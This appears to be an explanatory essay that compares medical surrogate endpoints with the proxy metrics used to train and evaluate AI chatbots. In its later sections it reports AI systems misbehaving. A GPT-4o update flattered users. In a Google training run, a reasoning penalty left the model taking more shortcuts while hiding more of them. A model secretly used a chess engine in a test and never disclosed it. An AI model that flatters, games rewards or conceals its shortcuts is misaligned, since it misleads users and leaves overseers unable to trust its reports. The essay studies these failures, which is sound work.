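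Hsiao and colleagues tried this on two trials that compared three HIV drugs with two. The marker was the change in CD4 count, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus in the blood. The treatment was harmful in 1.4% of runs, but that figure depends on how far the curves could bend. The researchers chose this limit because a single earlier trial cannot show how much the curves vary. Under the paper's formula, doubling the typical size of the bends would raise the figure to about 14%. The amount of virus is also a biomarker, so the example does not directly concern how patients felt or how long they lived.

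*A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) uses several earlier studies to estimate how much the curves vary. This removes the most arbitrary choice but assumes the new study's curves vary as the earlier ones did. The results also depend on letting the curves take a flexible shape. In one simulation with a true paradox risk of 7.8%, flexible curves gave an average estimate of 8.2%, while straight lines gave 84%.

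Their test on real patients was less convincing. They took data from schizophrenia trials and treated each of 28 psychiatrists as a separate study, with a short symptom questionnaire as the surrogate for a longer one. They set aside two psychiatrists, one whose patients had shown a paradox and one whose patients had not, and used the other 26 to estimate the risk of a paradox for each. The estimates were 0.15 and 0.02, which Hsiao and Parast present as evidence that the method can tell such studies apart. But the standard errors were 0.35 and 0.31, far larger than the difference between the estimates, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

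In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) address a different uncertainty, which arises because nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared both with and without a treatment. Trial data are therefore compatible with many patterns of individual benefit and harm. Their method scores the marker on the least favourable of a wide range of these patterns. A score near 1 means the marker explains most of the variation in how patients respond, even in that worst case. A score of 0 means the data do not guarantee that the marker is useful, although it may be.

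Liu and colleagues tested whether the change in kidney function after 18 months could stand in for the change after two years in a trial of 255 people with advanced kidney disease. The score was 0.60 when they learned the relationship from a trial of the drug dapagliflozin, 0.28 from a trial of a low-protein diet and zero from a trial of the drug aliskiren. The standard errors were between 0.18 and 0.27, so chance may explain much of the difference. The method also assumes that patients of the same age, sex and initial kidney function would have the same range of results in both trials, which is hard to believe when one trial tests a drug and the other a diet. They acknowledge that a good score does not by itself rule out the ordinary surrogate paradox, in which the average marker improves but the average outcome gets worse.

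Researchers can use these methods to find out how wrong an assumption would have to be before a promising result became a harmful one, but not to detect an unfamiliar toxicity in a trial that measured only the marker. If they had applied the methods to flecainide using data from safer drugs, the answer would have depended on whether they allowed for a direct effect as large as the one CAST found.

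### How often surrogate endpoints mislead

Famous cases can make surrogate endpoints seem to fail more often than they do, because people remember those cases for having failed. Other failures can go undetected. Doctors learned of the harm from encainide and flecainide only because somebody ran a large placebo-controlled trial, and many drugs approved on a surrogate endpoint never have one. Nobody has a reliable count of how often the surrogate paradox occurs.

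There is better evidence that surrogate endpoints make treatments look more effective. Ciani and colleagues cite a comparison in which trials with a surrogate main endpoint reported effects more than 40% larger, with a ratio of odds ratios of 1.46. If a trial that measured an outcome important to patients found that a treatment reduced the odds of a bad result by 20%, a similar trial with a surrogate endpoint would typically report a reduction of about 45% (0.80 ÷ 1.46 = 0.55). The 40% figure describes the size of the reported effects, not the share of surrogate endpoints that are wrong. A drug may change a blood test more than it changes survival, and the comparison involved different trials, which could have differed in other ways. A doctor or an insurer makes an error by treating the larger number as the benefit to patients.

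Researchers often do little to prevent that. Ciani and colleagues cite a review of trials published in 2005 and 2006, 107 of which used a surrogate endpoint as their main outcome. Only about a third of those 107 discussed whether anyone had validated the surrogate.

Surrogate endpoints have been scrutinized most closely in cancer drugs. Chul Kim and Vinay Prasad examined 36 FDA approvals between 2008 and 2012 that relied on one. After a median of 4.4 years, later trials had shown longer survival for 5, had failed to show it for 18, and had not reported on it for the other 13. The 18 failures do not mean that the drugs shortened life, and some of the trials were too small to detect a benefit or let patients switch treatments, which can hide one. In a 2015 review of trial-level studies in cancer, Prasad and colleagues found that about half of the correlations between effects on a surrogate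 endpoint and effects on survival were weak, and only about a quarter were strong. Those figures justify caution about surrogate endpoints for cancer drugs, but they should not be applied to the ones used for blood pressure or vaccines.

Some markers are hard to classify as successes or failures. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. One of the drug's two main trials found slower decline at the highest dose and the other did not, so the evidence was more mixed than Hsiao and colleagues suggest when they describe it as having no effect on patients. Lecanemab, a later drug that also clears amyloid, slowed decline modestly. Clearing amyloid may help, but measuring amyloid doesn't show whether the benefit is large enough for a patient or family to notice.

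Several surrogate endpoints have predicted patient outcomes well. Blood pressure has the strongest record, across drugs that work in different ways. In HIV, the amount of virus in the blood proved a much better guide than the CD4 count alone, and drugs that keep it very low have greatly extended patients' lives. Hsiao and Parast cite imatinib, which the FDA first approved for chronic myeloid leukaemia because it brought patients' blood counts and chromosome tests closer to normal. Longer studies confirmed that it extended survival. If the FDA had waited for those studies, many patients would have died before they could get the drug.

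LDL cholesterol also has a good record as a substitute measure, since statins and several other types of drug that lower it prevent heart attacks. But torcetrapib lowered LDL too, and more patients died, so trials still need to count deaths even when the substitute measure has a good record.

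## Setting goals about human wellbeing for AI systems

Companies that make chatbots mostly judge new versions by test scores and users' ratings, which are quicker to get than evidence of whether a version improves people's lives. In April 2025, OpenAI relied on these quick measures when it released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. It withdrew the version within days.

### Approval as a target

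A faulty update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI refines its models by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score a model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

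The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with users of the old one. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and trusted the users' ratings. It later called this "the wrong call". In the disputes over patient satisfaction and pain scores, researchers had to guess whether doctors were responding to the ratings, whereas OpenAI had put ratings directly into training. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody knows how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

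OpenAI promised to block future releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret advice that pleased them at the time. But someone who has grown dependent on a chatbot may stay satisfied with it for years.

Studies that measure loneliness directly have had mixed results. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that the relief recurred over a week of use. Fang and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and the use of text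 or voice, but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have used it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

A company that counted only hours of use could not tell comfort from dependence.

### Whether a better test score helps users

Before releasing a change, developers usually test it on a fixed set of tasks, often with another language model as the judge. They check the judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, points out that such agreement does not show whether a change that raises the score will also help users. For that, developers need trial-level surrogacy. Treating each past change to the product like a drug trial, they need to find that changes that raised the score more also helped users more.

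Suppose a company changes its customer-support chatbot, and a judge rates more of the new replies as correct. Human experts agree with the judge about every reply. The change is still useless, because the new replies are long and confusing and just as many customers give up and ask for a person.

Judges can also be biased towards one version. In an example based on Schultzberg's figures, the old version answers 63% of tasks correctly and the new version 65%. The judge passes 90% of the old version's correct answers but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar, and it wrongly passes 5% of incorrect answers from both. The old version therefore scores 58.55% and the new one 58.30%, so a real improvement looks like a slight decline. Testing more tasks would make these scores more precise but would not correct the bias.

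Random error can make a good test look bad. Suppose the true R-squared between a change's effect on the score and its effect on users is 0.6. Developers see only estimates of both effects. In Schultzberg's example, 80% of the variation in the estimated score effects and 50% of the variation in the estimated user effects is real, and the rest is error. The R-squared that developers observe is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.24, and they might abandon a useful test.

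They can correct for this by subtracting the known amount of error from the observed variation. The correction worked well on average in simulations with 200 past changes. But when the true R-squared was 0.5 and half the variation was error, a single estimate was still typically off by about 0.17.

Even with a true R-squared of 0.6, a company could decide on few changes from the score alone. Suppose it wants at most a 10% risk of releasing a change that does not help, and the same risk of dropping one that does. In Schultzberg's example, it could release changes that raised the score by at least 2.94 percentage points and drop those that lowered it by at least 3.02. These make up 20% of changes, and the company would have to test the other 80% on users.

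Once a company releases high-scoring changes without an experiment, it stops learning whether they help. If they later stop helping, its experiments on middling changes may not reveal it. Schultzberg recommends random audits, which means testing a random sample of high-scoring changes on users. The FDA is stricter, since it asks for a confirmatory trial after every accelerated approval.

### When the outcome is a click

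Schultzberg tried the method on 183 past experiments by Upworthy, a website that had tested rival headlines for the same article on its readers. A language model rated how clear each headline made what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. The corrected R-squared was 0.023. Under the resulting rule, the website could adopt a headline without an experiment only if its clarity score rose by 134 points. The scale's maximum was 100, so all 183 changes required an experiment, which was the right decision given such weak evidence.

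But clarity is arguably closer to readers' interests than clicks are, because a headline can attract clicks by hiding the article's point. An editor who dropped the clarity test for failing to predict clicks would be discarding the better measure. Schultzberg's examples of user outcomes are engagement, revenue and the rate at which a support system resolves problems, and only the last is close to what users want. The method can show whether a test predicts an outcome, but not whether the outcome benefits anyone. If OpenAI had used the method with thumbs-up ratings as the outcome, the flattering update might still have passed.

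Health research uses outcomes closer to welfare, and chatbots' test scores have sometimes predicted those outcomes poorly. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues in which people used language models to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios. The paper estimates how accuracy fell as conditions became more realistic.

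| How people used the model | Correct condition identified |
|---|---|
| A doctor wrote one complete question | 95% |
| A patient wrote one question | 83% |
| A patient and the model exchanged several messages | 64% |
| A person in the trial made the final decision | 34% |

People without a language model did about as well as people with one. Developers could have discovered the first 31 points of the drop with more realistic tests, but finding the last 30 required observing what people decided after the conversation. Raman and colleagues also describe a study in which health workers preferred notes written with AI help, although the AI did not help them direct tests to the patients who needed testing.

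### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut its designers did not intend. A coding model might write a program that passes the supplied tests without solving the problem.

In October 2026 Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) and a longer companion, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026). To estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to that reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any released model.

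According to passages from the report in Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

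If the 26% rise refers to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end of the run for every 100 at the start, and the number it did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone judging the run by what the model wrote would have thought shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

Encainide and flecainide also made a warning sign rarer while the danger grew. Those drugs increased the danger through a separate toxic effect, while the penalty made the model's reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. The penalty is more like a drug that lowers a patient's fever without treating the infection. Google could detect the problem because it also examined the finished solutions. Advice to a lonely person is much harder to check than a computer program, so the model's reasoning may be some of the best evidence available. This is a strong argument for Google's policy of not penalising what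 a model writes in its reasoning.

### Measuring outcomes and checking for harm

Developers should directly measure the outcome they care about where they can. In CAST, only counting deaths revealed that drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats were killing patients. To test a chatbot meant to relieve loneliness, researchers could offer it to randomly chosen people, then ask everyone months later how lonely they felt and how much time they spent with friends. Waiting for results can also harm people, as it would have harmed the leukaemia patients who needed imatinib. Quick measures are more defensible for changes that a company can easily reverse, provided slower studies continue.

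Asking people how they feel is not enough. Vesnarinone made heart failure patients feel better for some months but increased their risk of death, and users seemed to like the flattering GPT-4o. Developers therefore need a separate check for harm. Someone outside the product team should be able to stop a release, as CAST's monitoring board could recommend stopping the trial. Developers should also not use that check in training, because it may then become as unreliable as the reasoning in Google's run.

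A small test before release will miss rare harms. If none of a chatbot's 10,000 test users suffers a serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would be 30,000 people among 100 million users. The company has to keep monitoring for harms after release, and it needs a comparison group to tell whether the chatbot caused them.

### How hard to push a measure

The trials of normal haemoglobin targets in kidney patients showed that pushing a useful measure too far can do harm. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied a similar pattern in AI systems given a proxy objective, a target that stands in for what their designers want. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth considers a world in which happiness and beauty both matter, but people can measure only happiness. The value of the world is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and limited resources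 mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20.

The table follows one possible path from a world with 3 units of each, as somebody tries to maximise happiness alone.

| Stage | Happiness | Beauty | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Beauty partly sacrificed | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Happiness at its maximum | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

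Gaining the last quarter-unit of happiness requires giving up two units of beauty. If the world had started with 2 units of each, maximising happiness would have left it slightly better off, with a total of 4.25 instead of 4. Neth concludes that maximising a partial measure eventually does harm if losing some unmeasured good entirely would leave things worse than they are now.

Neth considers it plausible to stop pursuing a measure when outcomes start to get worse, then look for a better one. This requires someone to notice the decline in time, and in the ACCORD trial the excess deaths became clear only after several years.

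*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine flawed rewards in simulations. For five of them, programs did worse at the true goal as they became better at earning the reward, and in four of those cases the decline was sudden. In one case, a program controlled a car trying to join a busy road and was rewarded for the average speed of traffic. Smaller versions of the program let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road, which kept other traffic moving quickly but left the car's passengers stuck. The other four rewards caused no such decline, so a flawed measure is not always dangerous.

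Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more pessimistic about very capable systems. They prove that, under certain conditions, such a system will cause a catastrophe if it pursues almost any fixed goal defined by outcomes, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. A system that acted at random would lack the skill to do much damage, and limiting a system's capability by the right amount would avoid catastrophe and still produce valuable results. But the proof assumes that the system finds the best possible plan for its goal, so it is more a warning about extremely capable systems than a prediction about any particular product.

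Caution can also go too far. Blood pressure drugs prevented heart attacks and strokes even in people whose pressure was already below 120, so a doctor who stopped at the first normal reading would have denied some patients a benefit. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 conference talk, proposes checking whether further improvements in a measure still improve the goal, which is a better test than correlation. Trials have done this for blood pressure over a wide range, but nobody has done it for most measures of wellbeing.

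### Reporting outcomes separately

ACCORD's combined main outcome looked slightly better with intensive treatment, which hid the rise in deaths. An AI system's overall score can also hide a serious failure. In a sepsis system, for example, the small rewards can add up to more than the penalty for a death.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose giving an AI system many separate requirements, each with its own minimum standard. A self-driving car that imitated people very well on ordinary roads would still fail if it hit rare obstacles too often. Once the car met the standard for ordinary driving, further improvement on ordinary roads would not count in its favor. Developers would also leave some requirements out of training, then check whether the system met them anyway.

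This needs a lot of testing. The simplest proposed method uses about 3,500 new requirements to estimate the gap between performance on training requirements and on new ones to within 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1 and with 95% confidence. Someone must also write requirements that cover what people care about, since a system can pass every test and still fail at something nobody thought to include.

Minimum standards can also distort priorities. The 7% blood-sugar threshold rewarded doctors for a small improvement that reached it, but not for a larger one that fell short. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also use a version of the minimum standard that penalises larger failures more heavily. In medicine, this version would reward progress by the worst-off patients.

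Designers should be especially careful about rewarding intermediate steps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for a means can ruin a system's behaviour. If a system earns 20 points each time it reaches a goal, and each time takes 100 steps, it averages about 0.2 points a step. If designers add 1 point for every step spent in an intermediate stage, the system earns most by staying there forever. Rewarding lower lactate in sepsis carries the same risk. A wellbeing app that earned points for every supportive conversation, as well as for a user's recovery, could likewise learn to prolong the conversations.

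### Leaving trade-offs to the person affected

Patients with advanced heart failure disagreed sharply about trading survival time for better health, so an AI system that applied the average preference to all of them would serve many badly. When the person can answer, the system should explain the choice and ask which option they prefer. It should ask again later, because many of the heart failure patients changed their minds after they left hospital.

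Asking people what they want works less well when the system influences their preferences. A chatbot could lead a lonely user to prefer its company, and that preference could then be treated as a reason to continue. Some choices also affect other people, and some people cannot answer. A program that predicts an unconscious patient's wishes may help, but it should not replace asking patients who can speak.

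Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, is consistent with several of these lessons. It asks Claude to consider people's long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate requests, to avoid flattery, and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. It mostly explains reasons for behaving well instead of giving a formula, but sets firm rules for some especially dangerous cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight. Accepting such oversight somewhat resembles letting an independent board stop a trial even when the investigators believe in the drug.

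Even with a written statement of values, Anthropic has to judge whether Claude's answers fit it, and a score based on that judgement could have its own flaws. Marklund and colleagues say their argument covers rewards derived from a constitution. To find out whether people who use Claude for a year are better off, somebody would have to study them.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

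Chatbot companies run randomised experiments, as medical researchers do, and can run them much faster, but a short experiment may miss effects on friendships or mental health that take months to appear. Medical researchers can also usually find a comparison group of patients who have not had a new drug. This becomes hard if nearly everyone uses similar chatbots, and even people who avoid them may have friends and colleagues whose behaviour has changed.

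Medicine also gets slower feedback than AI development, but on a more stable product. Doctors prescribed rhythm drugs for years before CAST, whereas OpenAI recognised its mistake within two days of completing the release. Fast feedback helps with obvious problems but is little use for those that develop slowly. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a year-long study of users' wellbeing would have covered several different versions. A pill keeps the same ingredients for decades, so researchers have time to build up a record of its effects.

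Doctors can nearly always agree on whether a patient has died, but researchers have no equally clear record of whether a conversation made someone's life better. The answer may depend on whom they ask and when.

The most important difference is that a capable AI system may look for flaws in the way researchers measure it, which a drug cannot do. Hospitals are a closer comparison, because the transplant doctors in Newark knew which date counted and planned around it. But an AI system could try far more strategies than a hospital's staff, and a company could deploy the same flawed system to millions of people at once.

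It is not always clear when a system is exploiting a flaw. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure its ability to play chess. The model used a chess program available on the computer in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final answer. But a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. When Hoang defined ability as the model's own reasoning, the model did not use the program in any of five attempts and lost every game. The clearer instruction solved the problem here, although the earlier ambiguity hardly justifies the failure to mention the program.

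Cheating may also be getting rarer. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports a finding that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is encouraging, but Google's run is a reason to check that cheating has become less common and not just harder to see.

### Whether AI systems pursue proxies at all

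Some researchers reject the idea that AI systems pursue proxies for human welfare. Neth acknowledges that it is controversial to treat AI systems as maximising anything. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that rewards strengthen some patterns of behaviour during training, and that the trained system need not seek rewards. On this view, GPT-4o flattered users because training had made agreeable answers more common, not because it was seeking approval.

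This is a good reason to doubt that every imperfect reward will lead to ruthless maximising. It is less reassuring about ordinary failures, because training on a flawed reward can produce bad habits even in a system that never tries to maximise that reward.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead reject the assumption that developers should try to maximise human preferences. They argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, which the people affected could agree on. Medicine already works partly this way. Doctors should tell a family about a poor prognosis even if this doesn't raise anyone's measured welfare. In Newark, a better survival statistic might have reduced the pressure on the transplant team, but the doctors' main failure was to withhold information that Darryl Young's sister needed.

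Role-based standards can protect people from being treated as numbers to improve, but they can also be wrong about what helps, as accepted medical practice was when doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide.
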